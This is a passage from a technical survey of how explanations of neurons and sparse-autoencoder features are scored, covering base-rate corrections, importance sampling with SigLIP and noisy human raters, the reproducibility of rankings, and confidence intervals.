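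Generated text can also make a feature look better than it is. EleutherAI points out that a language model asked to write about "stop" might produce only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't". Tian and colleagues' prompt explicitly discourages new kinds of variation, so the text it produces is unlikely to reveal gaps outside the range of the original examples.

Searching real text for passages that fit the explanation avoids artificial sentences, but it is slow for rare concepts. If one passage in 100,000 fits, finding ten takes about a million judgments, unless a keyword search can narrow the search. The mix of phrasings can also differ between real and generated text. If a feature fires on "won't stop" but not on "don't stop", its precision on real text depends on how common each phrase is, while a generator may write equal numbers of both. Natural proportions are necessary for summarising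 ordinary text, but someone building a monitor may care more about the unusual wording that the feature misses.

When a feature doesn't fire on a generated sentence, an easy follow-up is to take a real passage that already activates the feature and replace the original phrase with the crucial phrase from the generated sentence. If the feature now fires, the problem was probably the generated sentence. If it still doesn't fire, either the feature misses a case it should cover or the explanation is too broad.

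## How can an explanation be scored without bias from the choice of examples?

An explanation's recall, precision and correlation with the activations are properties of the whole reference corpus. To calculate them exactly, we would need the activation on every input and a label for whether each input fits the explanation. The activations are easy to compute, but the labels must come from a person or a language model. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) estimates that paying people to label 50,000 images for a single explanation costs about $600. Researchers therefore label a small sample and use it to estimate the scores for the whole corpus.

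A uniform random sample is unbiased but usually too small. An average ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so 180 random images have an 84% chance of containing none of them. The labels are then all negative, so we can't calculate a correlation. A sample of top-activating examples avoids this problem, but it measures only recall, and only on the strongest inputs.

### Top-and-random scoring

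Bills and colleagues compromised by scoring explanations on five top-activating and five random excerpts, which they called top-and-random scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for this. First, neurons fire rarely, so random excerpts seldom include a representative range of activations. Second, many neurons are polysemantic and may have no simple explanation, but researchers still want to know whether the method would work if each unit had a single meaning.

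An explanation can score well by covering only the concept behind the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. Such a score is useful for testing an explainer, but misleading about how well the explanation describes a particular neuron.

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were quite low on random excerpts alone and more encouraging on top and random excerpts combined. A later forum post, *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, uses the same procedure and plots average scores separately for top-and-random, top-only and random-only excerpts. Separate scores are better than a single mixed score because readers can see how much the mixed score depends on the top examples.

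### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a scorer uses an explanation to predict which texts activate a feature. It accepts 90% of the texts that do and 5% of the texts that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, precision is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

Now suppose the feature fires on 0.1% of the texts in the corpus. Among a million texts, the scorer accepts 900 of the 1,000 that activate the feature and 49,950 of the 999,000 that don't. Precision is 900/50,850, or 1.8%. The explanation and the scorer are the same in both cases, but some measures change far more than others:

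| Measure | Balanced test | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.8% |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Average of the two success rates | 92.5% | 92.5% |

A scorer that rejected every text would be 99.9% accurate on the whole corpus, so high accuracy there doesn't show that an explanation is good. The last row averages the share of activating texts accepted and the share of non-activating texts rejected, as Neuronpedia's fuzzing score does. This average doesn't depend on the firing rate, so it doesn't reflect that nearly all the accepted texts are non-activating.

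The correction is to weight each group of test passages by its share of the corpus. Divide the corpus into groups, or strata, such as the ten deciles of the feature's activations and the texts where it is silent. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the corpus, and the scorer accepts a share s_h of the passages tested from it, then

precision = (sum of W_h s_h over the activating strata) / (sum of W_h s_h over all strata).

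Recall has the same numerator, but its denominator is the sum of W_h over the activating strata. Deciles all have the same share, so their recall is a plain average, but value intervals need the weights. In the earlier exponential example, the lowest of ten intervals contains about 60% of the firings. If the scorer accepts 40% of the passages there and 95% in each of the other nine intervals, the plain average is 89.5%, but true recall is 62%.

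Weighting removes most of the bias but can leave a very uncertain estimate. EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones. If a feature fires on 0.1% of passages, each non-activating passage in the test represents about 2,500 times as much of the corpus as each activating one. If the scorer accepts 5% of non-activating passages, there is a 36% chance that it accepts none of the 20, in which case the estimated precision is 100%. If it accepts one, the estimate is about 1.8%, and if it accepts two, 0.9%.

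To show that precision is at least 50%, a researcher would need to show that the scorer accepts fewer than about 0.09% of non-activating passages. With random passages, the scorer would have to accept none of about 3,300. It is more efficient to test more passages that the scorer is likely to accept wrongly.

Close negatives are such passages and can form their own stratum. Suppose a neighbouring feature fires without the original one on 0.5% of passages. A program can count this share from stored activations. If the scorer accepts 60% of these passages and no other non-activating ones, precision is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.003), or 23%. Treating the close negatives as ordinary random passages would make precision seem far lower. The remaining passages still need some testing, because precision would fall to 18% if the scorer accepted only 0.1% of them.

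The weights also make the result specific to one corpus. If the same feature fired on 2% of texts in another corpus, and the scorer's two acceptance rates stayed the same, precision would be 27%. The acceptance rates may also change. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the test data, because they describe a correlation without explaining the mechanism behind it.

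### Sanity tests for scores

A good score should fall when an explanation becomes too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures do this by changing the labels of concepts that matched real units in vision and language models. They imitated an explanation that is too narrow by removing a random half of the positive labels, and one that is too broad by adding positive labels at random until their number doubled.

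They then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale where the measure's range is 1. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also for simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and fired at various rates. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
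|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Average of the two success rates | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |

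AUC is the chance that an activating input gets a higher predicted value than a non-activating one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different cutoffs for what counts as fitting. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either is low. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

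Adding labels can't lower recall, because every activating input that fitted the explanation still fits it. This is why "animal" had perfect recall for the neuron that fires on pets. Removing labels at random lowers precision only by chance, in roughly half the cases, because the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit stays about the same.

Several other measures fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of inputs and has a perfect explanation. Doubling the number of positive labels halves precision, but lowers accuracy by only 0.0001 and the average of the two success rates by 0.00005. For concepts that occur in at least 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test. SAE features are usually far rarer than that, so their rarity matters for the detection and fuzzing scores in common use.

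Correlation passes the test when computed on all inputs but fails on a sample of top-activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and 25 at random. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs and we double its labels by adding it to another 0.1%, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of the 25 random inputs gets a new label. The score therefore depends mostly on the strong examples, much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why GPT-4's explanations of neurons could have high original scores but much lower F1 in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

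In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, such as the outputs of image classifiers, and checked whether each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.88. The same measure scored 0.66 on top-and-random samples, slightly below recall at 0.67, so this sampling removed its advantage.

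Passing the sanity tests does not prove that a measure is good. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can greatly change its score. The random labels are also artificial, since real explanations usually err by including or excluding a whole category. However, Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

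### Importance sampling

A correlation can still be accurate when strong activations are oversampled, if the calculation corrects for the oversampling. Importance sampling, the general technique for this, draws informative inputs more often and gives each of them less weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *Beyond Top Activations*, applied the technique to explanations of image neurons.

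Let aᵢ be the activation on input i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the input fits the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. Subtract the mean from each and divide by the standard deviation to get āᵢ and c̄ᵢ. The correlation over N inputs is then an average:

ρ = (1/N) Σ hᵢ, where hᵢ = āᵢ c̄ᵢ.

This is the expected value of h for an input drawn uniformly, with probability pᵢ = 1/N. Suppose we instead draw input i with some other probability qᵢ. Since

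Σ pᵢ hᵢ = Σ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ) hᵢ,

the average of (pᵢ/qᵢ)hᵢ over the new draws has the same expected value. An input that we draw ten times as often as before gets one-tenth of the weight. This works for any q that gives a positive probability to every input where h isn't zero, but some choices of q produce much noisier estimates than others.

The variance of a single weighted draw is

Σ qᵢ (pᵢhᵢ/qᵢ)² − ρ².

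Only the first term depends on q. It is the average of (pᵢ|hᵢ|/qᵢ)² over inputs drawn from q. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the first term is at least (Σ pᵢ|hᵢ|)². It equals this minimum when pᵢ|hᵢ|/qᵢ is the same for every input. The best q is therefore proportional to pᵢ|hᵢ|, which means drawing each input with probability proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation.

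Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the 0.1% of images that show a lizard and 0 on all others. For the explanation "lizard", h is 999 on the lizard images and about 0.001 on the rest. A uniform sample will usually contain only the tiny values, and occasionally a 999. The best q takes 99.9% of the draws from lizard images and gives each of those draws a weight of 1/999. Every weighted draw then equals the true correlation, which is exactly 1, so one draw would be enough.

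We don't know h before collecting the labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues replace c with a guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text and takes little compute to run. SigLIP's guesses determine which images people label, and the estimate uses those labels. The mean and standard deviation of c must also come from the weighted sample. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

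In the 2025 version, this method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error. In the 2026 version, the figure is about 13 times fewer.

### When the guess is wrong

A bad guess can produce very large weights. If SigLIP misses a lizard, q may be hundreds of times smaller than p for that image. The image will rarely appear in the sample, but when it does, it can outweigh all the other images. The errors would balance out over many repeated samples, but a researcher has only one.

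*Beyond Top Activations* limits the damage by making 20% of the draws uniform:

q = 0.8 q_SigLIP + 0.2 p.

Since q is now at least 0.2p, no weight can exceed 5. In simulations without rater errors, a suitable uniform share reduced the error by around 10% compared with none.

Even a weight of 5 is large for a rare concept. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, and SigLIP gives five of these almost no chance of being lizards. Only about one in 280 samples of 180 images will include one of the five. In the other samples, the estimated share of lizard images will tend to be about 10% too low. When a sample does include one, that image alone adds 5/180, or 2.8 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.1%.

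*Beyond Top Activations* uses 2,048 neurons from the image classifier ResNet-50 to measure how much the quality of the guess matters. Each neuron's explanation was the ImageNet class or broader category that correlated best with its activations. The table groups the neurons by SigLIP's AUC, which measures how well SigLIP tells images with the concept from images without it (0.5 is chance). The error is the average difference between the estimated and true correlations, as a share of the true correlation, using 180 images per neuron.

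| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling was never worse on average, but nearly all of its advantage came from concepts that SigLIP recognises well. More than half of the neurons were in the best group, which is unsurprising for explanations made from ImageNet categories. The saving could be much smaller for concepts that are hard to name or recognise.

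Researchers without a model like SigLIP can choose inputs by activation alone. The best version in the simulations used a sampling distribution q proportional to ā², again with 20% uniform draws. It was much better than uniform sampling but worse than using SigLIP's guess.

### Noisy raters

The calculation so far assumes that every label is correct. In the 2025 version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled 300 images for five neurons and were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 images, a rater with that error rate who labelled them all would accept about 44 of the images that contain the concept and about 6,500 that don't.

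The usual remedy is to collect several ratings and take the majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how common the concept is. Let β be the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has rated it, and η the rate at which raters err. If y of m raters say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

[β/(1 − β)] × [(1 − η)/η]^(2y − m).

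For example, if η is 23%, the error rate in the 2026 version, and β is 5%, then two yes answers from three raters give a probability of only 15%, while a majority vote would count the image as a definite yes. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. The estimate uses these probabilities instead of 0 or 1 labels.

β can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP's guess for each image. For an image without the concept, the average label under each method would be:

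| How to combine the ratings | Average label (should be 0) |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.23 |
| Majority of three | 0.13 |
| Bayes' rule, three raters, β = 5% | 0.03 |
| Bayes' rule, three raters, SigLIP says 0.1% | 0.001 |

The last method is so precise because it relies heavily on SigLIP, which is a drawback when SigLIP is wrong. The 2025 version limits SigLIP's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% and uses two raters. If SigLIP gives an image the minimum of 0.1% and both raters say yes, the probability that they are right is still only 4% by Bayes' rule, assuming the 13% error rate.

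This form of Bayes' rule also assumes that raters make errors independently and at the same rate on every image. Several people may misjudge the same ambiguous image, so three ratings can provide less information than the formula assumes. *Beyond Top Activations* tried letting the error rate vary between images, but this gave slightly worse results, perhaps because nine ratings per image were too few to estimate each image's error rate.

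The two versions differ considerably in the savings they report:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from importance sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Further saving from Bayes' rule | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Measured rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Images and raters per explanation | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost of scoring 1,000 explanations | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of about $90,000 |
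| Expected error of a correlation, using SigLIP's guesses | About 12% | About 20% |

The 2026 figures are the better guide because they come from a larger test, with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, and because the 2025 test deliberately used neurons with clear concepts. The higher error rate may also include mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which served as the correct answers. Even so, cutting the cost by a factor of about 40 makes a study affordable that would otherwise have cost as much as a researcher's salary.

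### What the corrected scores found

*Beyond Top Activations* used the method to compare five ways of explaining neurons, with 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.21. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.15, and two methods based on language models scored lower, with about 0.11 for MAIA and about 0.10 for Describe-and-Dissect.

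Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole activation range. They think the methods based on language models did worse partly because those methods use only highly activating images and produce explanations that are too specific. This fits the evidence from language models that explanations written from top examples miss more of the weaker activations, but the methods also differ in many other ways.

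Some of Linear Explanations' lead may come from using SigLIP twice, because this version of the method creates its explanations with SigLIP and the scores above use SigLIP again to interpret the human ratings. When every image had the same β, the scores in one classifier fell from 0.245 to 0.102 for Linear Explanations and from 0.157 to 0.093 for CLIP-Dissect, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). In the other classifier, the remaining lead was also not statistically significant (p = 0.06). However, noisier scores would also make a real difference harder to detect.

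All the correlations are low, partly because one concept is rarely enough to describe these neurons. In an automated test, Linear Explanations averaged 0.24 and 0.30 for the two classifiers with a single concept, and 0.38 and 0.35 with several.

The human ratings are not always worth paying for. In the validation test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as SigLIP combined with 100 human ratings per explanation, or as about 800 human ratings alone. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends automatic scoring for budgets under 100 ratings, a combination of the two for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings alone above 1,000.

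### Applying the method to text

All these tests of importance sampling used image classifiers. SAE features of language models would be harder in one respect, because they can fire very rarely. The "to be" feature, for example, fires on 0.005% of tokens. If its activations were all about equally strong, a sample of 180 tokens, with 80% drawn by ā² and 20% drawn uniformly, would contain about 144 firings and 36 random tokens. This resembles a top-and-random sample, except that the firings come from the whole activation range and the weights are correct.

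Such a sample would measure recall well but precision poorly, because only the 36 random tokens could include text that fits the explanation without activating the feature. Finding more of this text would require a way to guess, with little compute, which passages fit the explanation, such as an embedding model, a keyword search or a small language model. The weights would correct for wrong guesses on average, but if the guesses missed a common type of fitting passage, the estimate from any one sample could still be badly wrong.

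When a language model also supplies the labels, it will often repeat the same mistake if asked three times, so applying Bayes' rule as if the answers came from three different people would give too much confidence in the label. Researchers could measure the model's error rate on a few hundred passages that people have labelled, separately for passages that fit the explanation and those that don't. The second rate matters most for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of passages, wrongly accepting even 1% of the passages that don't fit would produce about ten false positives for every true positive.

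Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, estimating recall and precision from separate samples and combining them into F1. One sample is drawn from inputs where the feature fires and the other from texts that fit the explanation, so neither has to include rare inputs by chance. The average recall and precision that Huang and colleagues measured this way would give an F1 of about 0.56.

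## Do scores and feature rankings repeat on a new sample?

Any score based on a small set of passages would change somewhat on another set. Researchers can still use the scores to rank features if these changes are small compared with the differences between features. If the changes are large, a list of the ten best-explained features mostly reflects which passages happened to be sampled.

To test this, Van der Ben and colleagues generated explanations from their four corpora and also varied the examples drawn (five random sets of ten from a feature's 100 strongest passages), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases). They scored the resulting explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

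The target was about 250 features per condition in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, including for a comparison of three types of SAE with the rest of the pipeline held fixed.

### Two measures of agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

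The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes from run to run. If scores are normally distributed, two runs put a random pair of features in the same order 67% of the time at an ICC of 0.5, compared with 50% at an ICC of 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call ICCs below 0.5 poor and ICCs of at least 0.75 good.

Jaccard lift compares the overlap between the k highest-scoring features from two runs with the overlap expected by chance. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For random lists from N features, it is about k/(2N − k), and the lift is the observed overlap divided by that value. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share one feature have a lift of 2.6, and lists that share nine have a lift of 40.

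The table shows the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

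The ranking of features changes almost completely with a new sample of examples. The top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more between samples than random lists would. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score, and about nine of the top ten features by detection score stayed the same between paraphrases.

Averages can hide changes in feature rankings. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, while individual features changed rank. Paulo and colleagues found similarly steady medians on the Pile and RedPajama.

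Changes in the explanation are not the main cause of the instability. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. These differences must come from the test passages or the scorer.

### A shift shared by all features

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but for simulation and purity the averages changed greatly between draws:

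| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

If passages had been drawn independently for each feature, the average simulation score should have varied by only about 0.02, but it varied by about 0.6. The two models' averages also rose and fell together, although the models have different features. Something about each draw must have affected all features alike. The program may have reused the same random seed for every feature, and so picked the same ranks from each list of 100 passages.

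The version of the ICC used for draws counts a shared shift as disagreement. The published averages and standard deviations imply that without the shift, the ICC would be about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus on simulation, and 0.12 and 0.01 on purity. The rankings still barely repeat, but the negative ICCs come from the shift, so they don't support van der Ben and colleagues' description of the rankings as "less consistent than chance".

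### The error from twenty passages

The detection test uses ten activating passages and ten others. If the scorer accepts a share a of all activating passages and rejects a share r of all others, the score is the average of a and r, and its standard error is

½ √(a(1 − a)/10 + r(1 − r)/10).

When a and r are both 0.6, the error is 0.11. The average score across draws was about 0.61, and at that score the error is between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on how the mistakes divide between the two groups.

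The actual scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features. Sampling error alone could explain all of the differences between features, so we should expect a low ICC. The formula even predicts more variation than there was. The scorer's answers are probably not independent, perhaps because it judges many passages in one prompt and tends to accept a similar number each time.

Such a small test also produces ties, since scores can only change in steps of 0.05. The paper prints detection scores for seven example features, and all are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If many features tie for tenth place, the top ten depends on how the program breaks ties. This may be why the two explainers' top-ten lists for detection on Pythia shared only one feature, even though the ICC between explainers was 0.75. Ties could also make the lists look more stable than they are, if the program always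 breaks them in the same order.

A larger test would help. If all the noise comes from the choice of test passages, a test m times as long raises an ICC of R to

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R).

For detection on Pythia, where R is 0.18, raising R to 0.5 would take about 90 test passages, and raising it to 0.75 would take about 280. For Apertus, where R is 0.07, reaching the same two values would take about 260 and 790 passages. These estimates are optimistic because a new draw also changes the explanation, and more test passages can't correct for that.

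Scores from other pipelines may be more repeatable. Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 200 passages, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. The spread of their detection scores on the Pile suggests a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the choice of test passages were the only source of sampling variation, the ICC would be about 0.95. The true value must be lower because the examples shown to the explainer also vary, but it could still be far above 0.18.

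Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a token-level score, but their prompt asks for one number per text. With 20 texts and a true correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the simulation score is about 0.22, while the standard deviation across features within a draw was 0.21 to 0.35. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scores that close to chance can't rank features consistently, so the result is little evidence about versions of fuzzing with average scores near 0.76.

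### New corpora

A low ICC between corpora may reflect a real difference between them. For example, a feature that fires on programming keywords should be easier to explain from GitHub code than from Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that such differences can't explain poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two samples of general web text.

The argument is reasonable, but the published numbers support it only weakly. The reported top-ten lift for this pair of corpora is 0.68. With the 190 Pythia features active on all four corpora, two top-ten lists have a lift of 0 if they share no features and about 1.9 if they share one. A single pair therefore cannot have a lift of 0.68, which is also the average reported for all pairs of corpora on Pythia. The Pile is also more mixed than C4, so some specialisation could appear even in this pair. Two separate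 samples of the Pile would be a better control.

Comparing rows of the ICC table can also mislead, because a higher ICC doesn't always mean that scores changed less. For Apertus, a typical feature's detection score changed by about 0.11 between corpora and 0.05 between draws from the same corpus. The ICC is still higher between corpora (0.41) than between draws (0.07), because the features differed more from each other in the corpus comparison, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 instead of 0.05.

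Part of that wider spread may come from features with very few examples. The corpus comparison included features with only one activating passage, and the acceptance rate for such a feature can only be 0 or 1. About half of the Apertus features had fewer than ten activating passages.

### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the pipeline affects scores more than the SAE's architecture does. They divided the variance in scores among the four pipeline choices and the architecture. Architecture accounted for at most 2% of the variance for Pythia and at most 3% for Apertus, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%.

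This comparison favours the pipeline. When the corpus changes, each feature's score can rise or fall separately. Features from different SAEs don't correspond to each other, so a change of architecture can only shift the whole distribution of scores. Papers that compare SAEs usually compare average scores, which vary about as much with the architecture as with the corpus. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora.

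*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) judges such gaps more directly, by rerunning the tests in SAEBench, a common set of SAE evaluations, with five random seeds on the same SAE. For a difference between two single runs to be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five results. For one test of editing facts, the standard deviation was 0.001, so the smallest significant difference was 0.004. For another test, the standard deviation was 16% to 39% of the score at some settings.

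Applying the same calculation to the five draws gives a threshold of 0.026 for average detection on Pythia. The largest gap between architectures was 0.021, which is too small for a single draw to establish. For simulation, the threshold is about 0.9, which is too high for any useful comparison.

On Apertus, however, the detection threshold is only 0.008, and the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 while the other two scored 0.62. The gap between BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAE is about 0.7 pooled standard deviations, close to the usual cutoff for a large effect, although Van der Ben and colleagues call all the architecture effects on Apertus small. The gap may be an artefact, since the BatchTopK scores had a much wider spread, possibly from features with few examples.

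### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues list further limits of their study. They used one scorer, one layer per model and few versions of each pipeline choice. They call their variance estimates approximate because they did not test every combination. They also measured only whether scores repeat, which is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be valid.

*C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, tested each explanation on 15 new samples, first with GPT-5-mini as the scorer and then with GPT-5. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. Changing the scorer seems to matter much less than changing the passages, at least for two models from the same family.

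Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for future work. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, varying one factor (by default, which examples are drawn), and then calculate the ICC and the Jaccard lift. If the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2, they should avoid comparing the scores between papers, or do so only with caution.

The lift threshold is too lenient for short lists, since two top-ten lists from 250 features pass if they share a single feature. The check is still worth running, and averaging its repeated runs improves the scores without requiring any more runs. Averaging five draws would raise the ICC for detection from 0.18 to 0.52 on Pythia, and from 0.07 to 0.28 on Apertus. Rankings based on these averages would also contain fewer features that scored well by chance.

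They also propose a checklist of what every paper should report:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer and the number of activating and non-activating test passages. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate the sampling error.

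### Scores that repeat for the wrong reason

Repeated runs can't reveal a flaw that is the same in every run. Chen (2026) raises this objection to the study by van der Ben and colleagues in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using an example from Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests. In activating passages, the program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. In the other passages, it marks as many tokens as were active at all in an average activating passage. For GPT-2 features, this averages 1.9 marks in activating passages and 3.6 in the others.

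A simple program can use this difference to pass the test without the explanation. Given the number of marks the non-activating passages have, it scored 0.97, while the language models that used the explanations scored 0.84. A version that infers the number from the passages scored 0.90 on 500 new features.

The language models don't seem to have used the pattern, since the one scorer tested had the same average score when both kinds of passage were given similar marks. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks gives 0.97. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such shortcut next to each explanation score, and checking that shuffled explanations score badly. In one simulation test on ordinary passages, activations simulated from real explanations had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled explanations.

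The same study's result for rankings is more encouraging. Chen scored the same explanations on two differently constructed sets of passages, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. This result comes from only one scorer and about 50 features, but it suggests that rankings can stay largely the same when the passages change. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment by van der Ben and colleagues with larger tests.

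### Retraining the SAE

All these comparisons keep the SAE fixed, but a new training run produces a partly different set of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports higher detection scores for features that reappear in other runs than for unstable features, which do not. Perfect scores are about 4.5 times as common among the features that reappear. Explanations of unstable features more often mention letters, punctuation or parts of words. Detection scores therefore contain some information about groups of features, even if an individual score is noisy.

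Rankings by importance can be much less stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by how much worse the model's predictions get without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the model's states. Each run rebuilds this direction from different features. In the affected models, removing it before training raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

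### Confidence intervals for single explanations

Few papers give an interval for each explanation's score. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) gives them for SAE features of a robot-control model. The researchers tested 12 descriptions, each on about 24 video clips. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. Each description's score was uncertain by about ±0.2, so Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and claim only that the method works overall.

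The overall advantage over shuffled descriptions has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24 when only the clips are resampled, and −0.01 to 0.35 when the features are resampled too. The wider interval is the relevant one for predicting how well the method would work on new features.

An interval for the score doesn't show whether a new sample would produce a different explanation. For image networks, Yan and colleagues address this by reporting a set of labels. They resample the image collection 100 times, label the neuron each time, and keep the most common labels until these cover at least 95 of the 100 results. They prove a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right label, provided the label is in the vocabulary and fits the neuron better than every other label by a minimum margin.

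Applying this resampling method to language models would require 100 explanations per feature and a way to group those that mean the same thing. Resampling also can't reveal what is missing from the original corpus. If the corpus contains no legal text, its resamples won't either, so the explanations can look stable while omitting a feature's response to legal language.
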